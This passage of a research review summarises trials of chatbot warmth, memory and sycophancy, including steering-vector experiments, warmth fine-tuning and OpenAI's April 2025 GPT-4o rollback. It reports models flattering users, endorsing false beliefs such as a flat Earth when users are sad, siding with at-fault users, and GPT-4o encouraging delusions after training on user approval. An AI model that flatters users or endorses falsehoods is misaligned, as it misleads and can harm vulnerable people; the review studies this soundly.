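For most outcomes, repeated use mattered more than personalisation. Participants rated how close they felt to the chatbot by choosing one of seven pictures of the self and the AI. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 over the five days, and personalisation made no clear difference. People also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful. Because the topics changed daily and every group used a chatbot, the topics themselves could explain some of the increase.

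Participants' stated willingness to act on the advice also increased, but nobody checked whether they acted on it. In the first session, both personalised groups were *less* willing than the group whose chatbot knew nothing about them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. That cannot fully explain the result, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. They also note that the different instructions for the personalised chatbots may be responsible. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that personal information always makes advice more influential, even though it did in the UK trial.

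Memory did seem to affect how much people revealed. The number of personal details in participants' messages grew fastest in the memory group, but its members did not rate their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. People may confide more in a chatbot that remembers them without realizing it.

For someone in distress, the most important result is that participants ended the five days more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking other people. Before and after the trial, they rated how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, and a chatbot. After adjustment for the earlier ratings, the chatbot scored more than 0.6 points higher than friends and experts on a seven-point scale. However, the first questionnaire asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT and the last about the one participants had just used, so the change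 in wording may explain part of the difference.

The questions about people stayed the same, and participants became less comfortable asking people for advice in every group except the one whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot seems machine-like when it uses a bank of stored facts but human when it remembers yesterday's conversation, which makes it a more natural substitute for a person. But comfort also fell in the group whose chatbot forgot everything overnight, even though such forgetting is not human-like. Several of the topics also concerned conflict and hurt, and thinking about these for five days could have made participants warier of confiding in others.

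A group without AI would help to settle the matter, and another experiment had something close to one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was small but remained two weeks after the group went back to using AI. Participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

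This strengthens the case that chatbots can replace asking other people for help, even when users don't treat them as confidants. But 84.4% of the participants used AI most often for productivity. Someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort and has nobody else to ask could instead become lonelier after giving it up.

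## A month-long trial of a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, a team from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute (AISI), directly tested whether a human-like, relationship-seeking manner causes attachment. They randomly assigned people to warmer or colder versions of the same chatbot and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. Akbulut and colleagues had varied what a chatbot knew about its users, but did not set out to vary its warmth.

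### Making one chatbot warmer or colder

To make the chatbot warmer, the researchers used a *steering vector*, which directly changes the model's internal calculations. Written instructions to be friendly are imprecise, and users can undo them by asking for a different style.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them on to the next layer. Adding the right second list of numbers to the first can change the model's behaviour in a predictable way, for instance by making its replies friendlier. That second list is the steering vector. If *a* is the original activations and *v* is the vector, the altered activations are

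*a* + λ*v*

where λ (lambda) is the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. At λ = +1 the researchers add one full copy of the vector, which makes the replies warm and personal, and at λ = −1 they subtract one copy, which makes them cold and formal.

To find the vector, the team had three language models write thousands of examples in which one answer sought a relationship with the user and another avoided it. The team then trained *v* so that adding it made the first kind of answer more likely and the second less likely, while subtracting it did the reverse. They applied *v* at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 70B, a freely available model from Meta.

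*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) concluded that steering vectors needed more work before they could reliably produce the desired behaviour, but the checks in this case were encouraging. A preliminary study with 297 people found that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with no clear loss of coherence. When simulated users asked for a different manner, strongly steered versions barely changed, while chatbots that relied on written instructions became about 4 points less relationship-seeking on a 10-point scale when asked to. Scores on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little between λ = −1 and +1.

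Sycophancy did rise, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than the trial used. Other researchers have also found that training models to be warm makes them more sycophantic. The warm versions in this trial were therefore probably more agreeable, and the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

### Four weeks of conversation

The 2,026 participants were UK adults who, as a group, matched the census. They were randomly assigned to one of five versions of the chatbot, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1, for daily conversations of five to ten minutes. They were also randomly assigned to discuss emotional and personal topics or to debate UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 89% completed the month.

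Another 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. Comparing the two studies helps to show what repeated contact adds, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between them, so differences between the studies are weaker evidence.

Most of the results compare the two warm versions (λ above 0) with the two cold ones (λ below 0). The researchers left the unsteered version out of this comparison because users could easily change its manner through conversation.

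### Liking

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to keep playing after the pleasure has faded. Kirk and colleagues looked for a milder form of this gap between wanting and liking.

As a measure of liking, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, from 0 to 100, after every conversation. The warm versions led by 11 points on engagingness after the first conversation, but by only 4 points after the twentieth.

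The gap between ratings of the warm and cold chatbots narrowed over the month, and slightly more than half of that change came from people rating the cold versions higher rather than from disenchantment with the warm ones. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, while ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17. The warm versions lost only about 3 points over the whole month and were still more engaging at the end.

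Participants found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout. Warmth made the conversations more pleasant, but much of that advantage was gone after a month. A developer who collects ratings after a single conversation would see the warm version's 11-point lead and miss the decline, which supports the team's concern about training on first impressions.

### Wanting

Participants reported separation distress, the main measure of wanting, every week. Over the month, it was 6.04 points higher among those who used the warm versions. Their wish for AI company in the future was also 5.83 points stronger, after adjustment for their answers at the start. In the single-conversation study, warmth had no detectable effect on this wish a month later.

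Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, which is a natural time to feel sad about parting. The trial is therefore not strong evidence that attachment builds steadily from week to week.

Over the same period, people felt less understood by the chatbot and less connected to it, with scores falling by about 1.7 points a week. The decline was faster with the warm versions, although these still scored about 10 points higher over the month as a whole. People nevertheless became sadder to leave the chatbot, whereas in a friendship, attachment normally deepens along with understanding.

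The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did it, compared with 28% in the single-conversation study. Those who said goodbye also reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (66 points versus 36).

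But people were not clearly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones. The rate was highest for a moderately warm version, but it was also fairly high for the coldest, perhaps because people were curious about how it would respond. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

Signs of separation distress also appear outside the laboratory. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an outage at Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, during which posts in its Reddit community rose to more than 30 times their usual hourly rate. Many of the people who posted during outages described anxiety, restlessness or disturbed sleep. They were probably among the most attached users, since people who hardly noticed an outage had no reason to post.

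In the trial, the effects on wanting were small for the average person, at about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and they were effects on feelings and intentions. Gausen said in a talk on the results that people had actually sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less, but participants followed a fixed schedule and could not seek more during the study. The talk also described self-reinforcing loops of attachment, but the paper is more cautious. Its evidence is that people with more separation distress also had a stronger wish for AI company, and people who were keen on AI from the start might well score high on both.

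### The effect of the topic

The subject of the conversations also mattered, sometimes more than the chatbot's manner. The figures below are average differences in points on 0–100 scales.

| Outcome | Warm compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +5.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
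| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Wish for future AI company | +5.8 | +7.4 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

Warmth had more effect on how people felt about the chatbot, while emotional topics had more effect on how much they relied on it and confided in it. Between the first week and the last, the gap between emotional and political conversations grew from about 7 points to 10 for reliance, and from 4 to 9 for comfort with sharing personal information.

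The questions used to measure reliance may explain some of this. They included whether participants wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, which is more natural after talking about a troubled marriage than after debating pensions. Still, users in distress bring up emotional topics themselves. Making a chatbot colder might make them less sad to leave it, but would probably do less to reduce their reliance on it.

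The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had little effect on liking or health. It moved people's view of the chatbot about 3 points towards "friend" and made AI seem somewhat more conscious. Its effect may have been weak because people tended to think the warm versions were personalised even when those versions had no memory of earlier conversations.

### Moderate warmth had the strongest effect

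Because the team could set λ precisely, they could plot a dose-response curve. Engagement, attachment, the wish for future AI companionship and the view of the chatbot as a friend all peaked at about λ = +0.5 and were lower at λ = +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest an "uncanny valley" effect, in which people recoil from something that imitates a person too closely. Users may simply find it hard to believe a chatbot that claims to have had a childhood.

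The curve is relevant to ordinary products because the researchers scored the steered versions of Llama in the same way as the 100 models in their analysis of rising relationship-seeking, which let them place those 100 models on the λ scale. The median model released in 2025 was at about 0.27, with a margin of error from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

If this is right, a typical 2025 chatbot was already closer to the strongest dose than to the coldest versions in the trial. Liking and attachment also peaked at about the same level of warmth. A company that adjusted its chatbot's warmth only to please users could therefore unintentionally end up with the version users found hardest to give up.

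However, the researchers tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5. The main comparison was between warm and cold versions, but most developers don't face that choice. Making a chatbot at 0.27 somewhat warmer or cooler would probably change attachment by well under 6 points.

The estimate of 0.27 also depends on a single language model, GPT-4.1, which scored all the replies. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) found in *CoMPASS* that such scores can depend on which model does the judging. They ran 800 conversations between eight more recent models and an AI playing a user, who in most cases grew increasingly attached to the chatbot. According to their main AI judge, six of the eight models encouraged attachment significantly more when the user pressed for it in every way at once than in ordinary conversations. But a second AI judge reached the opposite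 conclusion in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons.

The two judges did agree on the order of the models, so the rise in relationship-seeking up to 2025 is probably more reliable than the exact figure of 0.27. Singh and colleagues also found that models from the same company behaved alike, which suggests that a company's training methods matter more than model size.

The rise may not have continued in every respect. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compared eight models with human supporters in conversations where people revealed more and then less about themselves. All eight models agreed with users more than the human supporters did, and did more to keep users engaged. But one of the newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored below the humans on anthropomorphic behaviour, so a chatbot can apparently become less human-like and still do both.

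### No benefit to health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. They reported differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary.

The warm and cold versions had nearly the same results, with differences of −0.02 for emotional health and +0.05 for social health. The margins of error make an average benefit or harm much larger than 0.1 unlikely. The warm versions improved people's mood about 3 points more during each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month.

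People who discussed emotional topics for the month ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. The earlier UK advice trial also found no lasting advantage in discussing personal problems over discussing hobbies.

This could mean that the emotional conversations did harm or that the political ones did good. To find out, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who had had only one conversation. The political group's emotional health was better by 0.16 standard deviations, while the emotional group's was about the same. The researchers therefore suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct damage but took time that people could have spent on something better for them.

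That explanation is plausible but not well established. People who joined the month-long study may have differed from those in the shorter one in ways that adjusting for initial health did not remove. It is also unclear why debating government policy with a chatbot would improve anyone's emotional health. A daily routine might help, but the emotional group had the same routine. The difference between the two topics within the main trial is more trustworthy because topics were assigned at random, but it is small and only just statistically significant.

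### One extra person in 23

Small average changes can hide larger changes in some people, so the researchers also estimated two trends for each participant, one for liking and one for separation distress. Both rose for about 45% of participants and fell for 19%. About 13% came to like the chatbot more but became less sad to leave it. The remaining 23% came to like it less but became sadder to leave it, a pattern the researchers called "dependency".

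It was more common with the warm versions. To express how much more common, Kirk and colleagues used the *number needed to harm*, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For warm versions compared with cold ones, the number is 23, from an odds ratio of 1.28. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Suppose that 21% of people show the pattern with a cold chatbot. This percentage is illustrative and does not come from the paper. The calculation is then:

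- The odds with a cold chatbot are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.266.
- The odds with a warm chatbot are 0.266 × 1.28, or about 0.340.
- Converted back into a percentage, this is 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or about 25.4%.
- The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

Another version of the paper gives an odds ratio of 1.32 and a number needed to harm of 20. The number needed to harm is 11 in one version and 12 in the other for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, compared with those who discussed political topics with a cold one. Discussing emotional topics with a warm chatbot was the trial's closest match to how people use companion chatbots.

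The figure of one in 23 is very uncertain, though it would amount to many people among millions of users. A rough calculation from the p-value reported with the odds ratio of 1.32 gives a plausible range from one in about 10 to one in well over 100. In the worked example, most people who show the pattern with a warm chatbot would also be expected to show it with a cold one.

The word "harm" is also debatable, because the pattern depends only on the direction of the two trends. Someone whose enjoyment fell from 80 to 78 while their sadness at parting rose from 20 to 22 would count, even without signs of dependence such as losing control over use or neglecting other parts of life. Kirk and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second analysis, in which the gap between the two trends was also larger in the warm and emotional conditions.

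A harder problem is that about two-thirds of participants became sadder to leave the chatbot. For them, the only difference between "dependency" and healthy engagement was whether they came to like the chatbot less. The warm versions started with higher ratings, so their ratings had further to fall. Some of the extra "dependency" cases may therefore be people for whom the novelty wore off, but who still liked their chatbot as much as users of a cold one did.

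### From paid volunteers to people in distress

Participants did not choose their chatbot, and the researchers paid them to keep coming back. Outside the trial, users who tire of a chatbot can stop using it, which should limit any harm. But users who become attached can talk for hours at night, and the trial could not detect such use because its conversations lasted ten minutes at most. The sample was also drawn from the general population, so the averages can't show whether lonely or distressed people respond differently.

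Even with these limits, the trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become to it. The chatbot's manner also affected what people believed about chatbots. Those who used the warm versions were more likely to see their chatbot as a friend. At the end of the month, they also rated AI in general about 11 points higher on seeming conscious and 5 points higher on actually being conscious, although most still doubted that it was.

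It remains unclear whether this attachment makes a chatbot better able to change someone's decisions. A person in despair might well give more weight to a friend's opinion than to a tool's output. Kirk and colleagues collected relevant data by having the chatbot discuss moral dilemmas with participants each week, along with whether they would give part of a £5 bonus to charity, but left those results for a separate paper.

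## Experiments with warm and agreeable models

Kirk and colleagues steered their chatbot to be warmer, but this also made it more sycophantic, so their trial could not show whether people grew attached to its warmth or to its agreement. Other experiments come closer to separating the two. Some researchers have changed a model's manner and checked whether its answers get worse, while others have changed how readily a model agrees and measured the effect on its users.

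### Five models trained to be warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether a warmer style makes a model less accurate. The researchers started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies as if a close friend of the user had written them, keeping every fact but adding empathy, reassurance and informal language. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and two sizes of Meta's Llama.

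Human raters judged the trained models to be warmer, and the models also scored higher on an automatic measure of warmth. The measure compares how likely a text is to follow words such as "my friend said" with how likely it is to follow words such as "the stranger said".

The original and warm versions then answered the same questions, which all had checkable answers. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The medical questions came from exams and were reworded so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. GPT-4o marked the answers. Two of the researchers also marked a sample, and GPT-4o's marks matched one researcher's 90% of the time and the other's 86%.

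Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points, and smallest for general knowledge, at 4.9. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Relative to those rates, errors rose by about 60% on average across the tasks.

### Sad users and false beliefs

People in distress rarely ask a chatbot quiz questions without any context, so the researchers made the questions more realistic by adding a sentence or two about the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot or how much depended on the answer. In some versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer.

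In one example, the user writes that they have been feeling down about everything, asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and then agrees that the Earth is flat.

When users stated a false belief, warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 12.1 points if the user also expressed an emotion. When users expressed sadness but stated no belief, the gap was 11.9 points, compared with 7.43 for questions without any personal context. (The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gave 6.8 instead of 7.43.) Anger and happiness had no clear effect.

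These averages hide large differences between models. The error rates below are the percentages of wrong answers each model gave when the user stated no belief, calculated from the accuracy figures in an appendix to the preprint.

| Model | Original, no context | Original, sad user | Warm, no context | Warm, sad user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 29.3 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 41.9 |
| Llama-70B | 21.5 | 21.5 | 26.3 | 32.9 |
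| Qwen-32B | 17.3 | 18.4 | 27.0 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-Small | 17.0 | 18.3 | 32.1 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 11.6 |

User sadness raised the original models' error rates by 1.3 points at most. After warmth training, the error rates of the two Llama models and Qwen-32B were roughly 7 to 12 points higher when the user was sad, while Mistral-Small and GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors.

Part of the argument for examining crisis use is that chatbots give worse answers when users show distress. This experiment supports that claim only for some models, and only after they were trained to be warmer. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models, became less accurate after warmth training, but it was no less accurate with sad users than with others. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones could behave either way.

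The sad messages were also fairly mild. Users mentioned bad news, setbacks or a discouraging month, which is nothing like a message from someone considering suicide, and the questions that followed had little to do with the user's troubles.

### Ruling out other causes

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations.

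**General ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

**Refusals.** Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the training had not simply weakened their safeguards.

Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate.

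**Cold training.** The team also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the type of question. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

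Cold training is the most informative of these checks because it used the same method and conversations but did not do the same damage. This is strong evidence that something in the warm replies caused the damage, but it doesn't identify what, since the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

Validation is one possible explanation, because the instructions for rewriting the replies asked GPT-4o to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. In principle, a model can validate a feeling without endorsing the belief behind it, for instance by saying that hopelessness is understandable after a bad month but that the situation can still improve. But a model trained on thousands of validating replies may endorse the belief as well.

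### Agreement without a human manner

If agreement causes the harm, an agreeable chatbot should affect people the same way whether it sounds human or mechanical. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in part of their *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first measured how common sycophancy is. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

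Three experiments then tested the effect on people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

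| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, human-like or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as written by a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects also appeared in what participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

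People still preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Some described it as objective or honest even though it had only repeated their own view.

In the first experiment, sycophancy had about the same influence on participants' sense of being right and their willingness to make amends whether the replies were warm and informal or neutral and machine-like. People trusted advice less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

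This result is evidence against the idea that chatbots distort people's judgement mainly by seeming human. It also suggests that a company could stop its chatbot from claiming to have feelings without reducing this problem. But participants in the first experiment read a single reply about an imagined conflict, with only about 200 people for each combination of tone and content. The researchers could have missed a small effect of tone and could not have detected one that builds up through attachment over weeks.

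The comparison also exaggerates the effect of agreement alone, because the other replies criticized what the participant had done. Some of the difference could come from that criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared three chatbots. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, the challenging one questioned them, and the neutral one presented several points of view without taking sides. The researchers used a second step to remove any remaining approval from the neutral chatbot's replies. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone, so the comparison comes closer than Kirk and colleagues'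 trial to varying agreement alone.

In their longest experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to use one of the three chatbots or none. Over three weeks, the chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal problems. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because careless approval could do the most harm there.

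At the end of the experiment, people in the sycophantic group were less satisfied with their social interactions than those in the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with others. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. Well-being did not differ among the three chatbot groups.

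The drop in satisfaction is small, and the team had preregistered the measure as exploratory. The comparison is also between two chatbots, so it does not show that the sycophantic group became less satisfied than they would have been without AI.

The likely explanation is that people compared the chatbot with their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points. Satisfaction was more closely related to this gap than to how well the chatbot seemed to understand them. However, these are correlations within an experiment, and people already disappointed in their friends might also rate a chatbot's understanding more generously.

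A shorter experiment points to a more immediate risk for someone in distress. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem, and were slightly more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough. That feeling may be a good outcome for an everyday worry, but a suicidal person who has it after confiding only in a chatbot may not tell anyone who could help.

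In another experiment, people rated the sycophantic version of a chatbot higher on emotional support than the neutral one, even though both had the same instructions on tone. Warmth and agreement are hard to separate because training a model to be warm can make it agree more, and agreeing more can make it seem warmer.

Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people felt less understood as the month went on, especially by the warm versions. Agreement may therefore keep its appeal longer than warmth does, but the trials also differed in country, topics and length.

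In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that, compared with a neutral conversation, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective. The large effects in the *Science* study may therefore be due in good part to the critical replies. If so, removing praise is not enough, and developers also need to make chatbots disagree openly at times.

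### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI unintentionally produced the same problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

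OpenAI acknowledged that, as well as flattering users, the new version had encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and reinforced negative emotions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that this version had supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

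OpenAI's explanation fits the concern about training on approval. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had made several changes at once, including some to how the model used memory, so it could not be sure how much each had contributed.

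Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the positive user reactions helped to hide the problem, which user approval had helped to cause during training.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delay. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose between several personalities. That choice may not help much, because when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood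 them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Later models seem to have improved only modestly. In *When AI Gives Advice*, by Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others with experience of giving advice rated replies to 50 requests for help with self-discipline, without knowing who or what had written each reply. They found GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, slightly less focused on pleasing the user than GPT-4o, but preferred GPT-4o on every other measure, including warmth and likely effectiveness. Many users had also publicly asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back.

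A company that reduces sycophancy can therefore expect complaints, although GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways that could explain the preference. The comparison with human supporters in *Beyond Small Talk* showed that the problem still existed in 2026.

### Whether warmth and accuracy must conflict

Chatbots' tendency to agree with users explains much of this evidence, but not all of it. Sycophantic replies distorted people's judgement even in a machine-like tone. However, the warm models in the *Nature* study made more mistakes even when the user had stated no belief, so warmth training apparently also reduced accuracy in ways that agreement doesn't explain.

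A warm model isn't necessarily less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed the models to be warm without changing their training. Qwen-32B still made more errors, but the preprint's appendix shows that Llama-70B made fewer. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 82.5% on plain questions and improved slightly with sad users, but fell from 71.9% to 68.2% with sad users who stated a false belief.

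The human experiments are further evidence that the conflict is avoidable. Cheng and colleagues included replies that were warm and human-like but still told participants they were in the wrong. The neutral chatbot in the three-week study had the same instructions on tone as the sycophantic one. Even so, it may be hard to get a model to produce warm disagreement reliably.

The more defensible conclusion is that warmth and accuracy tend to conflict unless developers intervene. The conflict appeared with fine-tuning, steering and, less consistently, written instructions. It may come from training text, since people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, or from raters who reward kind answers over correct ones. The *Nature* study did not test these explanations. Commercial developers may have better ways to make a model warm than fine-tuning it on rewritten replies, although smaller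 companies that build companion chatbots may well use a similar method.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of honest but caring disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They have not tested either approach. The second seems particularly relevant to users in despair, whose false beliefs are seldom about easily checked facts. Someone who writes that nothing will ever help them needs a reply that takes the feeling seriously and disputes the belief, and such a reply can't be graded against an answer key. The researchers found early signs that warm models also side with users too often when giving personal advice.

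## Comparing vulnerable users with others

People who say that human-like chatbots are riskier for vulnerable users may mean one of three things. Vulnerable people may prefer such chatbots, they may use them more, or the same amount of use may affect them more than it affects other people. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

Researchers can test which chatbot people prefer by asking them to choose between two, and can study how people use chatbots through surveys or chat histories. It is harder to test whether a chatbot affects vulnerable people differently, because researchers have to give the same chatbot to vulnerable people and to others, and compare each group with similar people who did something else. Even then, the two groups may not get equally good answers, since some models trained to be warm make more mistakes when users are sad.

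The claims also have different practical consequences. If the same amount of use harms vulnerable people more, a chatbot that is safe for most users may still be dangerous for some. If the only difference is that vulnerable people use chatbots more, they could still be harmed more, because someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night is exposed to far more of its influence than someone who talks for ten minutes. In that case, a limit on use might protect them.

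### Which style adolescents prefer

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested which of two chatbot styles 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents preferred. Each participant read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the relational version, the chatbot behaves like a best friend: "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the transparent version, it is supportive but points out that it is a machine: "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting". Both chatbots encourage the student to speak to the group.

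The adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Among the adolescents, 66.8% said they would rather use the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally. These percentages exclude 27 adolescents who didn't want to talk to either. Parents were more cautious on their children's behalf: 53.4% chose the relational chatbot and 28.8% the transparent one. The wording may have contributed to this gap, because the parents' question described the transparent chatbot as the "honest" helper and the children's question did not.

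Kim and colleagues' averages suggest that adolescents found one style more helpful than the other, although the paper concludes that they found the two similarly helpful because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). The gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which the paper counts as a real difference. A simple comparison of each adolescent's two helpfulness ratings would also find a significant gap. The published averages and spreads give a p-value of about 0.002 even on the least favourable assumption about how the two ratings varied together.

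The published analysis adjusted for background characteristics such as age, which may explain the discrepancy. If researchers enter age in this kind of test as a plain number of years, the test can estimate the gap at age zero, which is so far outside the data that the estimate is very uncertain.

The averages suggest that rules requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human could make them seem slightly less helpful to young users. But the transparent chatbot was also rather stiff, citing research and talking about what "many students" feel. Adolescents might find a chatbot that mentions it has no feelings but is otherwise friendly just as helpful as the relational one.

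The researchers then compared the adolescents who preferred each style, using standard questionnaires with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Measure | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of family relationships (parent's rating) | 46.6 | 51.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |

Those who preferred the relational chatbot also had poorer relationships with other children than those who liked both chatbots equally. Parent-rated depressive symptoms did not clearly differ, and the differences in social isolation were too uncertain to rely on.

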